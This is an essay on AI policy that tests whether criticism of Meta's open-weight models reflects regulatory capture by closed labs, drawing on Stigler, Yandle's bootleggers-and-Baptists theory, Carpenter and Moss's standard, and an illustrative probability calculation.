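It is also hard to credit the critics of 2023 with the closed release of Muse Spark, which came more than two and a half years after the protest outside Meta's office. Meta published several stronger generations of Llama in between. It also published Muse Spark's weights six months after the closed release, which would have been odd if it had been giving way to the protesters.

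The case that outside pressure changed Meta's behavior is stronger for its release thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers promised governments that they would publish policies for dealing with severe risks. Meta published its first such policy in February 2025, setting out the levels of danger at which it would restrict access to a model or stop developing it. Twenty months earlier, the senators had asked about roughly the same thing. But Meta made its promise to several governments, and the closed labs made it too.

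Meta's current practice also resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023. Meta kept Muse Spark under its own control for six months before publishing a version of it. A company that only wanted to sell its newest model for a while would do the same, so this is not evidence that Meta accepted their argument.

### The senators' framework and the Commerce Department's report

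In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework under which a new oversight body would have licensed developers of models like GPT-4 if they tested their models before release, managed risks and reported harmful incidents.

Llama 2 probably would not have needed a licence. Touvron and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on the 57-subject exam and Llama 2 scored 68.9, so a threshold near GPT-4's level would have covered OpenAI's best model but not Meta's. A later Llama model would probably have crossed it.

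The framework did not ban open weights, but an open developer would have found some of its conditions harder to meet. OpenAI can look for abuse in its own records, while Meta would have to learn about most incidents from the police, the press or the victims. How much this mattered would have depended on what the law required a company to do about incidents it could not observe.

The senators never turned their proposals into a licensing law, and Congress has not enacted their evaluation bill of September 2025 either.

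In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights are widely available. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting such models. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, watch for dangerous abilities and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

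This was close to what Meta had asked for in its submission to the agency, though the agency did not accept that open release would always be safe. The agency had looked for evidence of the danger that open weights added beyond closed models and information people could already find, and the critics of 2023 had offered little.

The Biden administration issued one rule about model weights, in its last days in January 2025. The Commerce Department rule controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted models whose weights were already public. Security officials worried about foreign governments stealing weights, a risk that doesn't apply to weights anyone can download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

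### Federal policy in 2026

By 2026 the federal government openly favoured open weights. In November a White House official called "strong support" for them the administration's "clear and long-standing policy", according to a Reuters report carried in HeadTopics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

The most important decision came in August, when the administration settled how it would test powerful models before their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the tests apply only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and would most likely affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open models from American companies are exempt. Although the tests are voluntary, executives thought it would be risky to refuse one, so the closed labs carry a burden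 that an American developer of an equally capable open model would avoid.

Outsiders cannot examine the terms of the exemption. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

The government had already acted much more forcefully against a closed lab in June. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

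The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic complicates the effect claim. A closed lab's ability to withdraw a model would help it comply with some of the rules that critics sought, but that ability also made the order possible. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, the order would have come too late to keep them from foreigners.

Competition with China explains much of the support for open models. Two Republican House committee chairs urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power. Officials also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the Chinese developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These proposals would limit who uses Chinese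 models, but would not stop Meta from publishing its own.

Some proposals now ask for more open releases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting the leading labs cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule. Independent evaluators would have to approve each model first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted similar checks to determine whether a company could publish weights, while the Manhattan Institute would make them part of an agreement to publish.

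The administration's support has limits. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

### Completed and attempted capture

Regulatory capture is complete only when an industry has bent a public rule or decision in its favour. The closed labs have won no such rule on open weights. Congress did not create the licences, the Commerce Department advised against restrictions, and the 2026 testing programme exempts the labs' open American rivals. Federal policy on open weights suits Meta better than it suits the closed labs, and anyone who says that the closed labs captured it has to explain why.

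A company that lobbied for a licensing requirement to keep out competitors would have attempted regulatory capture even if Congress ignored it. The failure of the senators' framework therefore does not clear OpenAI or anyone else of trying to use it that way. Evidence of an attempt has to come from what a company asked for, what it told officials in private and whether it believed its own warnings.

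The same test applies to companies that profit from open models. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote to the government to oppose "premature restrictions" on open weights. Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed his letter, while Anthropic declined. Open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia got the exemption from testing that it wanted. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the exemption would count as capture only if Nvidia's influence had produced it against the public interest. Whether it harms the public depends on how dangerous the exempt models are.

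## What does outside pressure show about the capture charge?

The outside pressure on Meta in 2023 is good evidence against the agency claim, that the critics acted for the closed labs, at least in the case of the protesters. It is weaker evidence against the origin claim, that the labs invented or knowingly inflated the danger. It has almost no bearing on the alliance claim, which predicts that the critics are sincere, or on the effect claim, which does not depend on anybody's motives. The theory of capture helps explain these differences, because it gives companies, moral campaigners and legislators different roles.

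### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". The state can compel people to do things, which no company can, and he listed four things an industry might want from that power: a cash subsidy, a limit on new competitors, measures that affect rival or complementary products, and fixed prices. He expected most industries to prefer a limit on competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it.

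A rule against publishing weights would restrict a rival product, much as the butter producers in Stigler's example wanted to suppress margarine. Free models that anyone can download compete with the models that closed labs sell access to, and the competition has become closer since 2023. Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, but by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Closed labs therefore have more to gain from a limit now than they had when the senators wrote to Meta.

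Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states had set by the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, so he expected them to press hardest for low limits where their own hauls were short. Limits were indeed lower in those states, and higher where farmers owned many trucks and where good roads could bear heavy ones. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. In Texas and Louisiana, the plainest cases, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

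Protecting their roads gave states a good reason to limit truck weights, and the railways had a selfish reason to want the same limits. Stigler's figures suggest that both reasons mattered. A limit on open weights could also have both kinds of reason behind it, and finding the selfish one would not show that the good one was false.

Politicians are the sellers in this market. An industry gives a political party votes and resources in return, which can include campaign money, contributed services and jobs for party workers. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to support his opponent. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified him with it ever since.

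If legislators are the sellers of regulation, the letter from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley is a different kind of evidence from a protest. Protesters have no part in the sale, but the senators would be the people the closed labs had captured, if there was any capture, and the letter to Meta might have been one of the things they supplied. Two senators worried about fraud would have written the same letter. We cannot tell from the letter alone which happened, so it should not count as independent confirmation that open weights are dangerous.

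To judge whether the senators were captured, we have to look at what they received and what they were willing to do to the closed labs. A charity paid for a former OpenAI employee to work as a fellow in Blumenthal's office. This was a contributed service in Stigler's sense, but it didn't come from a closed lab. Harsh words at a hearing are weak evidence against capture, because a captured legislator could say them too. Hawley's attempt to make it easier to sue AI companies is stronger evidence, since it would have cost the labs money.

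Stigler also argued that an industry has trouble getting a rule it wants when the people the rule would hurt are few, rich and able to act together. Meta fits that description. The failure of licensing is therefore compatible with his theory even if the closed labs wanted licensing, which makes the theory hard to test on this case. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists the fact that Stigler "overclaims" as the first weakness of his article.

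### Bootleggers, Baptists and Marc Andreessen

In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that many of them already knew it, and that people from the affected industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want rules because rules protect them from competition.

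He modelled his account of how companies get such protection in a democracy on the Sunday closing laws, which both Baptists and bootleggers supported. He thought the method worked best where there was an "overarching public concern" whose supposed solution also moved money from one group to another. AI meets that condition. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25 per cent said the same of its benefits.

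The bootleggers need the Baptists to get a ban through a legislature. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, observes that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough, since hardly anyone would vote for a law to help people who sell illegal whiskey. According to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Yandle argued in 1999 that "durable social regulation" develops when two very different groups both demand it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called the idea "perhaps novel but crude".

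Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI on 6 June 2023, the day the senators wrote to Meta. He is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) said the Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". He said the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open source.

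He thought the bootleggers would win because they were cynical operators and the Baptists were naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the banks took over the reform and are now much larger. He argued that campaigners provide cover for profiteers even when the campaigners are right. He proposed "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

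Andreessen claimed more than an alliance between Baptists and bootleggers. He first wrote that "a cynic would suggest" that some Baptists were also bootleggers, namely the people whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". A few paragraphs later he stated as fact, no longer attributing the view to a cynic, that some of the Baptists were bootleggers. One of the links in this passage leads to a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris confronted Mark Zuckerberg over Llama 2 three months later.

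Andreessen didn't name the chief executives he was accusing. When he repeated on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", Fortune (2023) asked his firm which companies he meant, and a spokesperson declined to give examples. Without names, the accusation is hard to check, because the closed labs did not all want the same things.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people are far too quick to diagnose capture. For them, capture requires that regulation put an industry's interest before the public's "consistently or repeatedly", and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry that benefits from a rule has not necessarily captured the regulator, since the benefit may be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

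They ask anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused much of the shift. Few accusations meet this standard. They think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but they have some doubts even about that. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed a single new main airline since its creation in 1938.

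Carpenter and Moss argue that a letter that generations of scholars have quoted as proof of capture proves only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. In the letter, written in 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up a commission to regulate railways. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing very little, and would come to share the railways' views.

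William Falcon's remark about OpenAI and Congress is much weaker evidence than Olney's letter, because Falcon had no part in the arrangement he suspected. Even a memo showing that a closed lab hoped to use the senators against Meta would prove only what the lab intended.

The charge over open weights also fails the other two requirements. Policy has not shifted, since no American rule has restricted the publication of weights. There is also no agreed account of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed, and calling it capture when special interests bend policy away from the intent of those laws. Congress has passed no law on open weights, so there is no such intent to measure policy against.

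Recent writing on AI policy often uses a looser standard. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture. Its researchers found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, which took place between 2023 and 2025. The cases help show how companies try to influence policy, but a case reported in a news article may fit a pattern and lack the intention and resulting change that Carpenter and Moss require.

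Most of this work is concerned with rules that are too weak. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI policy should confront capitalist interests instead of accommodating them. A 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), is subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. On their account, companies use the language of safety to escape rules, whereas Andreessen accuses them of using it to obtain rules. To a scholar who mainly fears weak regulation, the people outside Meta's office were resisting a large technology company, and Meta was the obvious party to suspect of regulatory capture.

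Critics from outside the industry may not speak for the public. Carpenter and Moss note that activists can capture a policy too, for instance if they value safety or the environment more than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and that an AI regulator could come under the influence of lawyers, hospitals, schools and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. So someone could accuse the protesters of attempting capture even if OpenAI gave them no help, but would have to show that the public cared less about the danger than the protesters did.

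### The origin claim

If the closed labs had invented the danger of open weights, outsiders would probably have started to worry after the labs did, with little evidence beyond the labs' word. The worry would also probably have been rare among people who favored openness or stood to gain from it.

The record does not fit the capture charge well. Open Philanthropy had doubts about open distribution six years before LLaMA, and Yoshua Bengio developed his after a career of supporting open source. The central argument against open release, that nobody can recall published weights, does not depend on who makes it. Andreessen himself agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he thought the remedy should be existing criminal law and better defences.

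The claim that the labs knowingly inflated the danger is harder to test through outsiders, because they can sincerely repeat an exaggeration. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that legislators rely on the dominant companies for expertise. Campaigners such as Max Tegmark, who quoted Sam Altman, had the same problem in 2023. Dario Amodei's estimate about biological weapons came from a company whose models outsiders could not fully examine.

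This is the best reply for someone who holds the origin claim, and it works better for the most extreme dangers than for ordinary ones. Anyone could download LLaMA and test whether it would write a scam note. Open weights also let independent researchers check some of the warnings about open weights, including the warning that safety training is easy to remove. But no comparable public test in 2023 settled how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

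Experts have not reached a consensus since then. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts were split over whether to ban future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. That split could come from honest uncertainty or from a scare campaign that convinced half of them.

Many people who use open models still believe the origin claim. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run such models themselves, and found critics who saw "safety" as a front for regulatory capture and centralised control. The study is evidence of what these users think about the labs' motives, but it doesn't show what those motives were. Comparing the closed labs' lobbying with what their staff believed in private would give direct evidence about the origin claim.

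### The agency claim

If outsiders were acting for the closed labs, one would expect them to ask for rules that suited the labs and avoid asking for rules that hurt them. They would probably also attack Meta, go easy on OpenAI, and depend on money that a lab could cut off.

The protesters and the Future of Life Institute fit this description badly, given what they asked of the closed labs. The record is less clear for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

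Andreessen says that being paid is enough to make a person a bootlegger. But this changes his own definition, which was somebody who would profit from rules that hold back competitors. A researcher with a grant to study AI risk may profit from alarm, but does not get a share of OpenAI's sales if Llama disappears. The payment is a reason to check the researcher's work for exaggeration, but it is not evidence of loyalty to a closed lab. Andreessen's test would also make nearly everyone a bootlegger, including anyone whom Meta or a venture capital firm pays to defend open models.

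The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, made a similar objection. He noted that Andreessen never examined his own motives, although he would become much richer if AI succeeded. Jacobs also followed the link Andreessen gave for his claim that universities pay people to attack AI, and found a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

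A more careful supporter of the agency claim could say that a front group would sometimes criticise its funder to look independent. This is possible, so no protest can prove independence. The strength of a protest as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the critics were independent than if they were agents. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this reasoning.

Suppose that independent critics would have held a protest at Meta with probability 0.3, and that agents of the closed labs would have done so with probability 0.2. The protest then favours independence by

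0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 to 1.

Suppose also that independent critics would have protested at the closed labs with probability 0.3, but that agents would have done so with probability only 0.03, because labs rarely pay people to demand that they close down. Those protests favour independence by

0.3 / 0.03 = 10 to 1.

A sceptic who starts out thinking the critics are four times as likely to be agents as to be independent gives independence a probability of 20 per cent. The protest at Meta should raise that to about 27 per cent, and the protests at the closed labs, taken alone, should raise it to about 71 per cent. The protest at Meta is poor evidence of independence because both agents and independent critics would have had reason to hold one.

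The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.03. A sceptic who thinks front groups commonly stage protests against their own funders might put it at 0.15, which would cut the ratio from 10:1 to 2:1. The sceptic would need a reason to believe this, such as an example of a company that paid people to demand an end to its main business.

The two protests are probably not independent evidence, because a group that has organised one protest already has the volunteers, banners and contacts for the next. Multiplying the two ratios to get 15 to 1 would be correct only if, for either kind of group, holding one protest made the other neither more nor less likely.

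Suppose that independent critics who have already protested at a closed lab go on to protest at Meta with probability 0.45. Suppose that agents who have protested at a closed lab did so only as cover, and go on to Meta with probability 0.9, since Meta was the target all along. The second protest then favours agency by 2 to 1, and the two protests together favour independence by

(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.03 × 0.9) = 5 to 1.

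That is a third of the strength the multiplication gave, and it leaves the sceptic at about 56 per cent instead of 79. With other figures the two protests could reinforce each other, so nobody can know their combined strength without considering how they were related.

The calculation also applies only to people who protested at both places. PauseAI did not officially organise the event at Meta, so the group's record at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is evidence about Elmore only to the extent that she shared its aims. She planned to turn next to a general pause, which suggests that she largely did.

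### The alliance claim

The critics' sincerity does not refute the alliance claim, because the claim assumes sincere critics. If the claim is true, one should find campaigners who believe what they say, have no arrangement with the labs and would be dismayed to learn that they had helped them, but one may find the same people if it is false. In the terms of the worked example, the ratio is about 1 to 1, so the critics' sincerity favours neither side.

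The protests at closed labs were good evidence against the agency claim, but they don't help rebut the charge here either. Baptists disapproved of bootleggers and would gladly have seen them arrested, but both groups supported the same Sunday law. Similarly, PauseAI could want OpenAI to shut down and Meta to keep its weights private, and OpenAI could have welcomed only the second demand.

Evidence against the claim would have to come from elsewhere, most directly from closed labs that opposed the limits the critics wanted or declined to use the critics' arguments. Altman's request to spare open source, in public testimony three weeks before the senators' letter, is some evidence of this kind. Brad Smith's praise for the senators' licensing framework points the other way, since the Center for AI Policy used that praise to persuade Congress. Neither shows a closed lab making the protesters'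 case against open weights to legislators.

A supporter of the alliance claim can answer that the two groups need not meet or even know about each other. This fits Yandle's theory, but it makes the claim hard to test, because almost any safety rule will suit some company, and that company will usually praise the people who proposed it. A convincing accusation should name the company, the rule it wanted and the occasion on which it used the campaigners, which Andreessen's did not do.

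His prediction that bootleggers win has also not come true for open weights so far, since Congress never adopted the licences. He might reply that it takes time, or that the influence now works through less visible channels. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason applies Yandle's theory to one such channel, regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new AI products together with regulators and advisers. The article warns that companies could learn there what their competitors are developing, which could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Such behaviour could harm start-ups whether or not they published their weights.

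Yandle's theory applies just as well to the defenders of open models. Mozilla and EleutherAI argue for openness on principle, while Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen's own firm stand to profit from it. Both groups had wanted something like the Trump administration's exemption of open American models from its testing programme. Anyone who dismisses the protesters because someone stands to profit from their cause would have to dismiss Mozilla for the same reason.

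### The effect claim

The effect claim is about what a rule would do and makes no prediction about outsiders, so it could be made equally against an honest campaigner and a hired one who proposed the same law.

Economists have good reasons to take the capture charge seriously. In a reassessment of Stigler described by the blog Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still protect large companies. For example, American drug makers must prove that a new medicine is safe and works, an expensive process that established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators.

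Peltzman also uses the Dodd-Frank Act as an example, but reads it differently from Andreessen. The act's rules were meant to make banks safer, and complying with them was so expensive that many smaller banks left the market. On that reading, large banks could gain from the reform without anyone hijacking it. The law can therefore illustrate the alliance claim or only the effect claim, and the growth of the large banks does not show which is right.

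The claim fits some of the 2023 critics' requests better than others. Recall orders and a licensing threshold just above Llama 2 would probably have favoured the closed labs, whereas a halt to training would have hurt them first. Elmore's request would have helped the closed labs most directly, yet she was among the critics least likely to be working for them, so a critic's independence is a poor guide to who would benefit from a proposal.

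People who believe the effect claim sometimes infer the intention from the result. Stigler encouraged this when he wrote that one should deduce the "truly intended effects" of a policy from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss reject the inference, quoting the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner is almost certain to find one.

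They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the rule still does more good than harm. A limit on open weights that helped OpenAI might prevent enough harm to be worth having. The sensible response would then be to change the rule so that it favoured OpenAI less.

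The best reply is that the public might benefit little or not at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that, under present conditions, policies aimed only at restricting access may make AI harder to observe without reducing risk proportionately. It cites a Chinese company that, despite severe limits on the hardware it could import, published a model that it claimed rivaled the leading closed ones. If determined developers elsewhere will publish anyway, an American limit would protect American closed labs from competition with Meta but do very little to protect the public.

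Vipul Ved Prakash made a related complaint to VentureBeat in 2023. He feared that panic about safety would hand the technology to "a few companies, who have proactively shaped the debate". His fear that a few companies would control the technology is reasonable whether or not he was right about who had shaped the debate. But it is an argument about the downsides of limits, which have to be weighed against the harm the limits would prevent.

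Open release also affects policy. Some forum users in *Open AI in the Wild* thought companies published weights partly to make regulation impossible, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once people everywhere have copies. No evidence shows that Meta released Llama for this reason. Still, each release reduced what a later Congress could do about that model, without Meta having to persuade any legislators.
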